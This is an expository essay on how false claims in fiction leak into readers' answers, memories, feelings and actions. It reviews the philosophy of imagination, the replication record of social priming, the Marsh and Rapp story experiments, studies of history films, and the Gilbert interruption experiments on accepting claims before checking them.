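# How false facts from fiction enter human belief, and what that implies for judging language models

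## What it means for fiction to leak into belief

People who know a story is fiction still carry parts of it into what they think, remember, feel and do. Psychologists study this effect through experiments on reading, memory and fear, and philosophers treat it as a question about how imagination differs from belief. The same question arises for language models, which learn from novels and jokes as well as encyclopedias.

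Suppose a person reads a short story in which a character mentions that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia. The reader knows the story is fiction, but when a quiz asks for Russia's capital a week later, they write "St Petersburg". The answer sounds plausible because St Petersburg was the capital until 1918, but the correct answer is Moscow. *Pretense and imagination* (Liao and Gendler, 2011) reviews experiments with similar results. People who encountered false statements in a story, such as the claim that most mental illness is contagious, became more inclined to think them true of the real world.

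Quarantine means keeping what people pretend, imagine or read as fiction from affecting what they believe and do in earnest. Leakage is any failure of quarantine, whether in answers, memories, feelings or actions. A single wrong quiz answer, such as "St Petersburg", is poor evidence of leakage, because some people would have given it without reading the story. Experimenters therefore need a second group that reads a neutral version. The leakage rate is the percentage of readers who give the story's false answer after reading it, minus the percentage who give it after reading the neutral version. If 30% of readers answer "St Petersburg" after the story and 10% do after the neutral version, the leakage rate is 20 percentage points.

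### Believing, imagining, supposing and pretending

Believing something means taking it to be true, while imagining it, in the sense that matters for fiction, means representing it without that commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011, revised January 2026) describes two main ways philosophers distinguish them. The first is that a belief is mistaken if it is false, but an imagining is not. The second is their effect on behavior. For example, a man who believes his trousers are on fire will pour water on them, but he won't if he only imagines it.

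Supposing is narrower. A person might suppose that a candidate wins the next election to work out what would follow for the economy. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a kind of imagining, and one proposed difference is that imagining tends to stir feelings and supposing does not. Liao and Gendler use "pretending" to mean behaviour. A child who pours from an empty plastic teapot is pretending, but most philosophers accept that a person can imagine the tea without pouring.

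Having a mental picture doesn't show which of these states someone is in. A person who reads a genuine news alert about a fire at a college may picture the flames and also believe they are real. A reader can also take in a sentence about a capital city without picturing anything.

The reader of the Russian story also has a true belief, that St Petersburg is the capital *in the story*. The philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan argued in 2020 that imagining consists of ordinary states like this one, so believing that Harry Potter studies at Hogwarts in the fiction is already a way of imagining it. On that view, a false fact could leak into an answer simply because the reader loses the "in the story" part of a true belief. Philosophers who treat imagining as a separate attitude from belief have to explain how a claim moves from one to the other.

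### Quarantine as the normal case

The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler argued in 2003 that games of pretense normally have two features, mirroring and quarantining. The original version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) explains both with an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, who invited children to a tea party with empty cups. When the experimenter tipped one cup over, the children treated that cup as empty and the other as full. This is mirroring, because events inside the game follow the rules of the real world. The children also quarantined the pretend spill, in that they did not expect the real table to be wet. Adults quarantine too when they imagine winning the lottery and do not expect a million dollars at the cash machine.

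Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a model to explain both mirroring and quarantining. In their model, the mind keeps beliefs in one store, the "Belief Box", and imagined contents in another, the "Possible World Box". They attribute mirroring to the stores' shared format, which lets the mind draw inferences from both in the same way. They attribute quarantining to imagination running "off-line", without the usual links to action.

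Gendler also described how quarantine fails. In affective transmission, a feeling that began in imagination constrains later behaviour, so someone who has imagined a tiger in the kitchen hesitates to walk in. In cognitive transmission, imagining a thing makes it come to mind more easily, so a person who has been imagining sheep may mistake a rock for a ram.

Gendler (2006) grouped such failures under the term "imaginative contagion", which is also the title of her paper. Contagion occurs when merely imagining or pretending something has effects one would expect only from perceiving or believing it. Her examples came from visual imagery, motor imagery (imagining moving one's own body), emotions about fiction, and social priming, in which exposure to an idea such as old age supposedly changes behaviour without the person noticing. She suggested that contagion is more common than philosophers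 had recognised. Martijn Blaauw replied in the same issue of *Metaphilosophy* with *Belief and pretense*.

The definition of contagion is wide enough to include cases where no one ends up with a false belief. The person at the kitchen door, for example, does not think there is a tiger inside. Even a long list of contagion cases may therefore include no one who has been misled about the world, and showing that a reader has come to believe something false about Russia requires further evidence.

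Rivadulla-Duró (2025), in *The Prima Facie View of Perceptual Imagination*, disputes the idea that quarantine is the rule and contagion the exception. On this account, associative memory treats a mental image as though it came from the senses and ignores any information about its source, so effects on feeling and behaviour are normal. Because the account covers only sensory imagination, it explains the tiger example well but explains much less about the capital of Russia, which a reader can take in as a sentence without picturing anything.

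### Which of the cases have survived replication

Social priming has fared worst. In 1996 the psychologists Bargh, Chen and Burrows had students form sentences from scrambled words. For one group, the words included several that people associate with old age. The researchers then timed the students walking down a hallway, and that group walked more slowly. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), a critical history of the finding, puts the effect at 1.04 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.79 in another, with 30 participants in each. An effect of 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

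Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the procedure with 120 students in Brussels, replacing the stopwatch with hidden infrared sensors. Students who had seen the old-age words took an average of 6.27 seconds to walk the hallway, not significantly different from the others' 6.39. The researchers then tested 50 more students, leading half of the experimenters to expect slower walking after the old-age words and the other half to expect faster walking. The sensors recorded slower walking only when the experimenters expected it (6.95 seconds against 6.52). When the experimenters expected faster walking, the sensors showed no difference, but the experimenters' own stopwatch times were shorter for the primed students.

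Doyen and colleagues concluded that the words and the experimenters' expectations both contribute to the effect. Their second experiment had only about 25 students under each expectation, so it is weak evidence for a particular mechanism. The failure in the larger first experiment is stronger evidence.

Bargh objected that the original experimenter had not known which students were in which group, and that the Brussels team had put an old-age word in all 30 of its sentences, which might have made the theme too obvious. These objections would be fair if only one replication had failed, but many have. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 social-priming findings. At least one of the original authors took part in 18 of them, and 12 of those gave a significant result in the original direction.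 None of the other 52, all run by independent teams, succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002 standard deviations.

Defenders of priming can cite *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which pooled 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. That effect held up under several statistical corrections for publication bias. But Replication Index notes that the preregistered studies in the collection, in which researchers commit to their hypothesis and analysis before seeing the data, had an average effect of 0.02. With a gap this large, the preregistered studies are the better guide because unwelcome results are harder to leave out of them.

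The record for old-age words is a little more mixed. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to replicate the 1996 study, both marked as failures. Replication Index adds one clear success, from 2011, and several small studies whose authors presented them as refinements of the effect, though the basic difference was weak or absent.

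Social priming would be an awkward example of contagion even if it were reliable. The students rearranged words and were not asked to imagine being old, so we would need a separate argument that the task involved imagination.

The evidence for emotional effects is stronger. In imaginal exposure, a treatment for phobias, a patient who fears dogs repeatedly imagines meeting one in detail. Rivadulla-Duró reviews clinical research in which imagined encounters first provoke fear and then weaken it over repeated sessions, in some studies as effectively as real ones. The patients know throughout that they are imagining. Several research groups have found this pattern over more than two decades, and clinicians rely on it.

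The evidence that motor imagery improves performance is broad, though breadth is a weaker test than independent repetition of one experiment. Nautilus' *Just Imagining a Workout Can Make You Stronger* describes golfers who imagined sinking a putt before taking it and holed 30.4 percent more putts than those who did not, and the original Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites studies of mental practice in more than forty sports. None of this involves belief, since a golfer who putts better after mental practice has not come to think that the imagined putts were real.

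In 1910 the psychologist C. W. Perky asked people to project mental images onto a dimly lit screen while faint pictures appeared on it, and they mistook the pictures for their own images. Segal's variants in the early 1970s produced the same confusion. These experiments support the claim that imagery and perception are hard to tell apart under poor conditions, but they did not test what people believe about the world afterwards.

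### Leakage in answers, memories, feelings and actions

Fiction can leak into a person's answers, memories, feelings or actions. It leaks into answers when the person states or endorses a story's false claim, and into memories when they recall an imagined event as something that happened. A cinema-goer who is frightened by a monster they know is an actor shows leakage in feelings, and one who then avoids their cellar shows leakage in actions. The four can occur together, but each can also occur alone, so an experiment on one is weak evidence about the others.

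The phobia patients' fear and behaviour around dogs change after they imagine a dog, but they still remember accurately that the dog was imaginary. A test of their fear would therefore find considerable leakage that a test of their memory would miss.

A 2014 experiment by Shidlovski, Schul and Mayo, which Rivadulla-Duró also describes, measured belief in the same people in two ways and got conflicting results. Participants imagined an event and then sorted sentences by pressing keys. They responded faster when sentences about the imagined event shared a key with true sentences than when they shared one with false sentences, as if the event seemed slightly true to them. But when asked directly, they acknowledged that it had not happened.

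Belief and imagination are sometimes associated with opposite outcomes. In a 1991 study, Oettingen and Wadden followed people through a year-long weight-loss programme. Participants who expected to succeed tended to lose more weight, while those who fantasised pleasantly about success tended to lose less. The study was correlational, so something else about the people who fantasised may explain their results. Still, if imagining success affected action only by producing belief in it, they should have tended to lose more weight too.

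Leakage into actions is the hardest of the four to establish. In a 1982 study by Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, 47.4 percent of homeowners who had pictured themselves using a cable television service later signed up for it, compared with 19.5 percent of those who had only heard about its features. Imagining the service may have driven the behaviour directly, or it may have given people an ordinary reason to think they would enjoy it. Fisher, in *Infectious Imagination*, discusses a student actor who caught himself using his character's walk and bad attitude around campus. Fisher separates immediate contagion, in which a state persists after the performance, from delayed contagion, in which it returns days later, and attributes the delayed form to habits built up in rehearsal. Such a habit is a real effect of pretending, but it involves no false belief about who one is.

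The reader who wrote "St Petersburg" may believe it, or may have written the first Russian city that came to mind, and might still look for the Kremlin in Moscow. To tell whether the reader believes the answer, an experimenter has to ask how sure the reader is, or test whether the reader relies on the claim when reasoning about something else.

Replication results for one of the four kinds do not apply to the others either. The failed replications of social priming weaken claims about actions. Neither those failures nor the success of imaginal exposure changes the evidence from the story experiments, which measure answers.

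### The competing explanations

There are four competing explanations of leakage. The first, acceptance before checking, is that understanding a claim already involves accepting it, and rejecting it takes further effort that an absorbed reader seldom makes. The second, the lost-source explanation, is that readers correctly take the claim as fiction at the time but later remember it without remembering that it came from a story. The third is that the story doesn't change what readers believe but triggers a separate state, such as the automatic, associative one that Gendler calls alief, which can make them feel and act contrary to their beliefs. The fourth, the useful-learning explanation, is that much of the background information in fiction is true, so readers do well to absorb it even though they sometimes pick up a falsehood.

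## Experiments in which readers repeat false facts from stories

All four explanations have to account for the same experiments, in which people read fiction and then answer questions about the real world. Most of these experiments follow the pattern set by *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003), which typically used false claims like the one about St Petersburg.

### The 2003 experiments

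Marsh and colleagues had people read short stories that referred to facts about the real world. *Facts from Fiction* (Houts, 2021), a master's thesis that adapted the stories, describes the method. Each story contained six of these references, and each reference had three possible wordings. In one example, the correct version says a character has sailed across "the Pacific Ocean, the largest ocean in the world". The misleading version says the character has sailed across the Atlantic and calls it the largest. The neutral version mentions the largest ocean in the world without naming it.

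After reading, the participants briefly did an unrelated visual-spatial task, so the stories were no longer fresh in their minds. They then took a general knowledge test with open-ended questions, such as which ocean is the largest.

Marsh and colleagues found that people who had read the correct version of a fact in a story were more likely to answer correctly. Those who had read the misleading version were more likely to give the story's false answer and less likely to give the right one. These effects appeared for both obscure and better-known facts. It is unsurprising that readers rely on the story when they don't know an obscure fact. The effects for better-known facts are harder to explain, since many readers could have answered correctly without the story.

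The researchers ran three experiments. Reading the stories more than once increased the effect, even though rereading gives people another chance to notice a mistake. A week later, the stories' influence was strongest on questions that participants had already answered in the first session, which suggests that writing an answer such as "the Atlantic" once helps to fix it in memory. A researcher who gives the same questions twice may therefore overestimate how long a story's influence lasts on its own.

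Marsh and colleagues also asked participants where their answers had come from. Participants knew they were using the stories, but reading a fact in a story also made them more likely to think they had known it before the experiment. This happened even with false answers that people rarely gave unless they had read the story, so few participants can have known them beforehand.

In 2004 Marsh published a set of such stories under the title *Story stimuli for creating false beliefs about the world*. The title implies that the stories change what people believe, but the test answers alone do not establish this.

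### Working out a leakage rate

The leakage rate compares the misleading version with the neutral one. An example with invented figures shows why other comparisons give a different number. In it, 100 people read each version of the ocean story and then name the largest ocean.

| Version read | "Pacific" (correct) | "Atlantic" (the story's false answer) | Another answer or none |
|---|---|---|---|
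| Correct | 70 | 4 | 26 |
| Neutral | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Misleading | 38 | 30 | 32 |

The leakage rate is 30 minus 10, or 20 percentage points, because 10 readers in 100 would have guessed the Atlantic anyway. Comparing the misleading version with the correct one gives 26 points, which is too high because it also counts readers who would have guessed the Atlantic if they hadn't read the true fact.

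Counting only the loss of right answers understates the effect. Correct answers fall 12 points, from 50 to 38. The other 8 points of leakage come from people who would otherwise have given a different wrong answer or left the question blank.

In *Reducing reliance on inaccurate information* (Rapp, Hinze and colleagues, 2013), 28 students read a 19-page story about a day at a college, in which the characters discuss 16 topics, including whether seat belts save lives and whether mental illness is contagious. Each student read accurate claims on half the topics and inaccurate claims on the rest. The students then judged whether statements about the topics were true or false, and they made twice as many mistakes on topics where they had read inaccurate claims as on the others.

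The doubling could have come from the false claims misleading people or from the accurate claims helping them. Rapp and colleagues therefore gave 28 other students a detective story of similar length that mentioned none of the topics. When researchers later repeated this pair of experiments, readers of the detective story made about as many mistakes as people who had read accurate claims, so the false claims accounted for most of the difference. This makes sense because students in a preliminary survey by Rapp and colleagues picked the accurate version of each claim about 92 percent of the time, which left little room for accurate claims to help.

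### How the form of the question changes the figure

Marsh and colleagues asked open questions, while Rapp and colleagues asked readers to judge statements true or false. Guessing affects the two kinds of test differently, so their leakage rates are not directly comparable.

Suppose 60 of 100 readers know which ocean is largest, and the misleading story persuades 10 of the other 40 that it is the Atlantic. On an open test where guessers almost never name the Atlantic, the share of readers who give that answer rises from about 0% to 10%, a leakage rate of 10 points.

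If the same readers choose from four options, about 10 of the 40 who don't know the answer will pick the Atlantic by chance after the neutral version. After the misleading version, 10 will pick it because of the story and a quarter of the remaining 30 will pick it by chance, for a total of 17.5. The leakage rate is now 7.5 points.

If the test asks only whether the Atlantic is the largest ocean, half of the guessers will say yes. The number of readers who give the false answer then rises from 20 to 25, so the leakage rate is 5 points. The story persuades the same 10 people each time, but some of them would have guessed wrong without it. In general, the leakage rate is *s* × (1 − *g*), where *s* is the share of all readers the story persuades and *g* is the probability that a guess gives the story's false answer. This assumes that the story persuades only readers who would otherwise guess.

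This arithmetic holds only if the test doesn't remind anyone of the story. Seeing "Atlantic" in a list may bring back a sentence that the reader could not have recalled unaided, which would raise the multiple-choice figure. Researchers can only find out which effect is larger by giving both tests after the same story.

False claims in a story still lead readers to make mistakes when they are allowed to skip questions. Researchers repeated the college story experiment with an "Unsure" button, so that students with only a vague memory of a claim did not have to commit to it. Students used the button for fewer than one statement in ten, and they still made more mistakes after reading false claims. In a further experiment, the researchers strongly urged one group to press the button unless they were very certain. That group made fewer mistakes but also gave fewer correct answers. The difference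 between true and false story claims did not shrink significantly, so most of the leakage probably does not come from people who feel they are guessing.

### The benefit of true facts

The same experiments show that people can also learn true facts from fiction. In the study by Marsh and colleagues, correct references in the stories raised the number of right answers for both obscure and better-known facts. In *Learning facts from fiction*, Marsh, Balota and Roediger (2005) gave stories to younger adults, healthy older adults and people with very mild or mild Alzheimer's dementia. Reading or hearing relatively well-known facts in the stories helped all these groups answer general knowledge questions.

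Fazio and Marsh (2008), in *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, found that correct facts in stories also helped early school-aged children at every age tested, but only the older children repeated the stories' errors. These results suggest that learning correct facts and repeating false ones have partly different causes. If children simply copied whatever they heard, the younger ones should have repeated the errors too.

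The benefit of reading a true fact in a story also depends on the rest of the story. Houts began some stories with two true statements and others with two glaring errors, such as saying that the Pilgrims arrived on the *Titanic*. A true fact later in the story helped readers more when the earlier statements had been true, so readers evidently gave some weight to how accurate the narrator had been. Houts found no matching effect for false facts, so the early errors did not clearly protect readers from learning them.

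### History films shown with accurate texts

Readers of Marsh's stories could usually check a false claim only against their own memory. In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning*, Butler, Zaromb and colleagues (2009) gave students the correct information during the experiment. The students read short, accurate texts about historical events and watched film clips on the same subjects. Each clip lasted about five minutes and contained one fact that matched the text and one error, according to Jarrett (2009) in *Movies like Elizabeth I can help students learn history*.

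The clip from *The Last Samurai*, for example, wrongly shows American soldiers coming to Japan to prepare the Imperial Army to put down a rebellion. The Japanese hired French advisers. In *U-571*, American sailors plan to capture a German Enigma machine, although it was the British navy that captured enough material to break the naval code.

A week later, the students took a test on the texts. According to Andrew Butler, quoted in Washington University in St. Louis' *Historical movies help students learn*, when the film and text agreed, students recalled the fact about 50 percent more often than after reading the text alone. This is a relative increase, so a rise from 40 to 60 percent of students would count as 50 percent. When the film and text conflicted, students recalled the film's error "sometimes as much as 50 percent of the time".

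The 50 percent error rate is the top of a range and includes any mistakes students would have made without the film. If 10 percent would have written "American" after reading only the text, the leakage rate would be 40 points. The true baseline may have been lower, because the text had given them the right answer. Even so, the film's influence was large for information that students had a reliable reason to reject.

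Butler, Zaromb and colleagues also told some students before the clip that popular films can be inaccurate. This general warning did not prevent the errors. Marsh and Fazio (2006), in *Learning errors from fiction*, similarly found that warning readers about errors in stories did not reduce their reliance on them.

A specific warning, which identified the error in the clip, worked much better. The researchers reported that it substantially reduced the effect, and Butler told the university that it "completely negated" the effect. The warning may have worked partly because it pointed students to the correct fact just before they saw the false one. A teacher can give such a warning for a film they have checked, but ordinary viewers would already have to know the errors to warn themselves.

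### Inferences from false facts

Readers can also pick up a false fact that a story implies but never states. Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012), in *Inferring facts from fiction*, wrote stories in which the reader had to combine two references to reach a conclusion. In an invented example, a diplomat flies to the capital of Russia in one sentence and lands in St Petersburg in another. A reader who combines these will infer that St Petersburg is the capital.

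Butler and colleagues had participants read stories containing correct, neutral and misleading references to facts. Readers could combine each reference with another in the story to draw a conclusion, and general knowledge questions then asked about those conclusions. Participants drew the inferences and remembered them whether or not they were consistent with the facts, and whether the two references were in consecutive sentences or many sentences apart.

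The phrase these readers gave was not in the story, so they must have understood the false reference well enough to reason with it. However, they may have been reasoning only about the fictional world, where the conclusion is true. A stronger test would ask them afterwards about something the story did not mention, such as which city they would fly to if they wanted to visit the Russian parliament.

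### Whether readers believe the answers they repeat

People may give a false answer only because it was the first to come to mind. Rapp and colleagues describe how this could happen when people are asked for the capital of Kentucky. The question prompts a memory of reading "Louisville", which can block the correct answer, Frankfort. Some participants may also assume that the experimenter wants them to use the stories. If these explanations are right, repeating a false fact from a story is weak evidence of believing it. They fit well with the 2003 study, in which people knew they were drawing on what they had read.

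Fazio, Barber and colleagues (2013), in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, found that stories misled people as much on facts they had known beforehand as on facts they hadn't. People were misled even on facts they had earlier given with the highest confidence. This gives some support to the view that readers repeat a story's answer because it comes to mind before the older one, since a passing remark in a story seems unlikely to overturn a firm belief about the capital of Russia.

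But readers do not always give the answer that comes to mind most easily. Houts compared plausible errors, such as the Atlantic being the largest ocean, with absurd ones, such as the Red Sea being the largest. Readers had seen both kinds equally recently but gave more false answers after reading the plausible ones, so they were screening what came to mind. This is only modest evidence of belief, because someone who is guessing will also prefer a plausible guess, and because "Atlantic" already comes to mind more easily than "Red Sea" as a large ocean.

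The instructions and the form of the test also matter. Rapp and colleagues told students to judge whether each statement was true in everyday life. The students saw the whole claim and could reject it without having to search for a word, but they still made more errors after reading false claims. The tendency to repeat a recently read name cannot explain this result, although a claim that feels familiar may seem true for a moment without becoming a settled belief.

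The source reports are harder to explain as mere repetition. Someone who was only borrowing "the Atlantic" from the story to fill a blank would have no reason to think they had known it for years. Participants' reports that they had known the answers before the experiment therefore suggest that the false facts felt like part of their own knowledge. This evidence is indirect, however, because people may have assumed they already knew any answer that came to them easily. The reports also support the lost-source explanation only in part. People who say they always knew a false fact seem to have lost track of where it came from, but those who knowingly answer from the story have not.

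Jarrett reports that in a second film experiment, with 54 students, those who repeated the films' errors were often confident in them and sometimes attributed them to the text. These students did not realize they were repeating a film. But the test questions were about what the texts had contained, so they measured memory of the texts and not, directly, belief about history. Still, a student who thinks a trustworthy text mentioned American soldiers in Japan probably believes the soldiers were there.

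Researchers also had readers of the college story rate their confidence in each true-or-false judgment. Readers were generally surer when they were right than when they were wrong, so many of the errors were tentative. After reading false claims, they became more confident in their wrong judgments and less confident in their right ones. If a false claim only supplied a convenient answer, it should not have made people who answered correctly less sure.

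The leakage rate doesn't measure that loss of confidence, because it counts only people who give the false answer. It also counts those people the same way whether they are convinced or half guessing. A leakage rate of 20 points therefore doesn't mean that a fifth of readers have acquired a false belief. Some probably have, but others hold the claim so loosely that they would drop it if they had to bet on it or plan a journey around it.

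## Whether readers accept a claim before they check it

Psychologists disagree about what happens as a reader understands a false claim in a story, such as the one behind the quiz answer "the Atlantic". According to the acceptance-before-checking explanation, readers accept a claim as they understand it. The opposing view is that readers compare a sentence with what they know while working out its meaning, so they can reject an obvious falsehood almost at once. If acceptance comes first, knowing that a story is invented gives little protection, because the reader still has to reject its false claims one by one.

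### Spinoza and Descartes

In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) traced the dispute to two seventeenth-century philosophers. René Descartes thought the mind can hold a new idea without judging it, and only later accepts or rejects it. Baruch Spinoza thought the mind accepts every idea as it understands it, and may reject it afterwards. On Spinoza's account, someone who hears that Brie attracts armadillos believes it for a moment before dismissing it.

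Gilbert and colleagues compared the mind to a library that holds a few works of fiction among millions of volumes. In Descartes's version, the librarian puts a red tag on fiction and a blue tag on everything else, so an untagged book is one nobody has examined yet. In Spinoza's version, the librarian tags only the fiction. This saves labour, but a newly arrived novel has no tag and so looks exactly like a work of fact.

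Once both librarians have finished, they give the same answers about every book, so an experimenter has to interrupt the work to tell the systems apart. If Spinoza was right, people distracted at the crucial moment should mistake false claims for true ones but not the reverse. If Descartes was right, distraction should cause both mistakes about equally often.

### The interruption experiments

In the first of three experiments, 35 students at the University of Texas read sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor" that supposedly defined Hopi words. The words were nonsense, so the students could not use prior knowledge. After most sentences, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. On some trials, a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. They later answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" by choosing "true",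 "false", "no information" or "never seen".

The second experiment replaced sentences with videos of smiling men. Women watched the videos and learned whether each man was really happy or only pretending, and a tone task interrupted some trials. In the third experiment, students memorised facts about an imaginary animal, the glark, and then judged statements about it. They had speed-read some of these statements about ten seconds earlier, without judging them.

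| Experiment | Correct on true items, without and with interference | Correct on false items, without and with interference |
|---|---|---|
| Invented words (interruption by a tone) | 55%, 58% | 55%, 35% |
| Smiling faces (interruption by a tone) | 60%, 65% | 65%, 35% |
| Glarks (speed-reading beforehand) | 92%, 96% | 83%, 76% |

Interference reduced accuracy only for false items, as Spinoza's account predicts. In the glark experiment, students did better on a false statement the second time if they had judged it the first time, and worse only if they had read it without judging it, so having seen a statement before does not by itself explain the errors.

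The results of the first experiment are less clear than the table suggests. Interruption reduced students' accuracy on false sentences by 20 percentage points, but the share they called true rose by only 12 points, from 21 to 33 percent, and this rise narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The other 8 points came from more answers of "no information" and "never seen". A student who remembers the sentence and answers "no information" fits Descartes's account, in which people can understand a claim and know that they have not yet judged it true or false. Each student also saw only two interrupted false sentences, so the percentages are imprecise.

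The experiment with faces most resembles reading a novel, because on half of the trials the women learned whether a smile was false before they saw it. The advance notice made no significant difference. Gilbert and colleagues took this as a sign that people cannot prepare themselves to treat incoming information as false. By the same reasoning, the word "fiction" on a cover would not change how a reader first takes in the sentences inside. But the analysis included only 18 women, and each saw just one interrupted false smile with advance notice, so the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

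In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone then tested whether the effect changes people's decisions. They gave participants false information about a criminal defendant in two experiments and about a college student in a third. The crime reports showed true and false statements in different colours. Some participants had to pick out the digit 5 from numbers crawling across the screen while they read. According to a summary on Read the Sequences, a collection of online essays, these participants recommended an average of 5.83 years in prison when the false statements excused the crime and nearly twice as long when they made it look worse. Participants who could ignore the numbers recommended 6.03 and 7.03 years respectively.

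The prison sentences are better evidence than the quiz answers because participants used the false statements to make a decision rather than just repeating them. But participants still had no independent knowledge of the crime, so a busy reader who remembered a statement but not the colour of its ink had no other way to tell whether it was true.

### Belief without exceptions

The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum defends a stronger version of Spinoza's view. In *Thinking is Believing* (2013), he argues that people believe every claim that comes to mind, whether they read it, hear it or imagine it. On this account, people believe for a time even what they only imagine, so quarantine can only remove beliefs after they have formed.

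A milder explanation of Gilbert's results is that people follow a rule of thumb, trusting what they hear unless they have a reason not to, because most of it is true. Mandelbaum replies that people can usually drop a rule of thumb when told it does not apply. He cites an experiment by Wegner, Coulton and Wenzlaff in which participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones. The researchers told them beforehand that their scores would be bogus. Participants who got high scores still thought they were good at the task, and those who got low scores thought they were bad at it.

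Mandelbaum also draws on research into personality questionnaires, in which some people tend to answer "yes" whatever the question. In one study, participants said "yes" more often when they had to listen for piano notes while answering. This could be because agreeing is automatic and disagreeing takes attention, or because tired or busy people simply give the most agreeable answer.

Mandelbaum distinguishes believing a claim, which happens automatically when a person considers it, from endorsing it, which is a conscious judgment. He uses this distinction to answer the objection that a person can consider the sentence "dogs are made out of paper" and be quite sure of not believing it. He argues that people have poor access to their own beliefs, so the same person can believe that dogs are made of paper and endorse the opposite. On his account, belief comes in degrees, and considering a claim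 raises belief in it roughly to the level at which it would normally influence behaviour.

This reply protects the theory but makes it hard to test. According to the theory, a reader who correctly writes "the Pacific" after a misleading story might still believe the answer is the Atlantic. Behaviour should provide a check, but people who consider the sentence about dogs being made of paper don't start keeping dogs out of the rain. Mandelbaum can say that people reject the claim before it affects what they do, but then the momentary belief leaves no observable trace and cannot explain why a reader gives a story's answer a week later.

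### Constructing disbelief in stories

The psychologist Richard Gerrig applied a similar idea to fiction. In *Psychological Processes Underlying Literary Impact*, Gerrig and Rapp (2004) argue that readers start by accepting what a story contains and must make a deliberate effort to reject any of it. They call this a "willing construction of disbelief". The phrase reverses the poet Samuel Taylor Coleridge's description of readers as willingly suspending their disbelief, which suggests that they begin as doubters.

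In an early experiment, Gerrig and Deborah Prentice measured how long readers took to judge claims that a story had discussed, such as whether brushing one's teeth is good for the gums. As Appel and Richter describe it, readers took longer to judge whether a claim was true in the real world if the story had given the false version. The story's version evidently interfered with what they knew, which fits Gerrig's account. But a reader who never believed the story could also be slow if two conflicting answers came to mind.

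If disbelief takes effort, readers should be more likely to reject weak claims when they have a reason to make that effort. Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis tested this in 1997 with stories that contained weak and unsupported claims, some of them plainly false. The stories were set at either the student readers' own university or another one. Students became more inclined to accept the claims only when the story was set at the other university, which suggests that the familiar setting prompted them to read critically.

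Wheeler, Green and Brock (1999), in *Fictional narratives change beliefs*, ran three exact replications. Each time, students who had read the stories were more likely to accept the claims, but where the story was set made no reliable difference. To try to explain the discrepancy with the original study, the researchers also measured how much readers enjoyed effortful thinking and how closely they had examined the stories.

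The protective effect of a familiar setting is doubtful, because three replications outweigh one original study. The finding that stories change agreement with their claims is much better supported. Together, these results support Gerrig's account only in part. Readers do absorb claims for which the story offers no evidence, but the 1997 results tied this acceptance to a lack of effort only through the setting effect.

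### Remembering the label or guessing it

Gilbert's experiments also depend on the assumption that a person who later answers "true" accepted the sentence while reading it. The person might instead have formed no opinion at the time, forgotten the label and guessed.

In 2005, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran an experiment with different sentences, which Mandelbaum describes in detail. Participants saw faces with statements about the people shown and learned whether each statement was true or false. Some statements were uninformative when false. Learning that a man does *not* drink tea for breakfast, for instance, suggests nothing in particular about him. Others, such as "this person owns a television", were informative when false, since a person without one is unusual. A tone task interrupted some trials.

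For statements that were uninformative when false, interruption led people to remember false statements as true and did not affect true ones, as Gilbert had found. For statements that were informative when false, interruption made no difference to either kind. This is probably because people turn an informative denial into a positive statement, an explanation that the Psychonomic Society's *How do we decide what's true or false* also gives. Someone who learns that "Amy is liberal" is false remembers that Amy is conservative, and doesn't need a separate "false" tag.

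Mandelbaum objects that people cannot know whether a claim would be informative if false until they have considered it. If they can consider it without believing it, they should be able to do so for every claim. He suggests instead that the informative denials were more striking, so participants would have spent longer thinking about a person without a television and remembered the label better.

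This explanation is reasonable, but it undermines the evidence it is supposed to defend. A denial like "A twyrin is not a doctor" is very dull. If people remember "false" well when a sentence is striking and badly when it is dull, then Gilbert's experiments may also have measured how well people remember labels.

Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder addressed guessing directly in a 2013 experiment. Participants read trivia statements from three invented people. Hans made only true statements, Paul made only false ones, and Fritz made equal numbers of each. One group knew this in advance. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate separately how often people recognised a statement, remembered its source and guessed. The group that knew in advance remembered Hans's and Paul's statements equally well. This favours Descartes's library, in which true books get tags as well as false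 ones. However, the experiment did not interrupt participants, so it did not repeat Gilbert's crucial test.

Guessing affects the share of correct answers. Suppose *m* is the chance that readers remember a statement's label and *t* is the chance that they guess "true" when they don't. The share of correct answers is then *m* + (1 − *m*) × *t* for true statements and *m* + (1 − *m*) × (1 − *t*) for false ones.

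| | No interruption | Interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of remembering the label (*m*) | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of guessing "true" (*t*) | 50% | 62.5% |
| Correct on true statements | 70% | 70% |
| Correct on false statements | 70% | 50% |

Interruption halves memory for both labels in this example, as Descartes's account predicts. But people also guess "true" more often, and the extra correct guesses exactly offset the memory loss for true statements, so the raw scores look like evidence for Spinoza's account.

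Gilbert and colleagues had thought they could rule out guessing. When students saw sentences that had never appeared before, they wrongly called 8 percent of them false and only 3 percent true, so they did not seem inclined to guess "true". They also answered no more slowly after interrupted trials, which suggested that the interruption had not made them unsure. The first argument is weak, because people may guess differently about a sentence they have never seen than about one they recognise but whose label they have forgotten. The second is somewhat better, although people can guess quickly.

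Nadarevic and Erdfelder later added the interruption. In an experiment with 65 participants and trivia statements, it damaged memory for both "true" and "false" labels, even in the raw scores. They then tested 86 people with invented Hopi words, the kind of material Gilbert had used. The raw scores reproduced Gilbert's pattern, with losses only for false statements. But when they used the model to separate memory from guessing, they found that interruption had damaged memory only for the label "true". In both experiments, the interruption made people more likely to guess "true".

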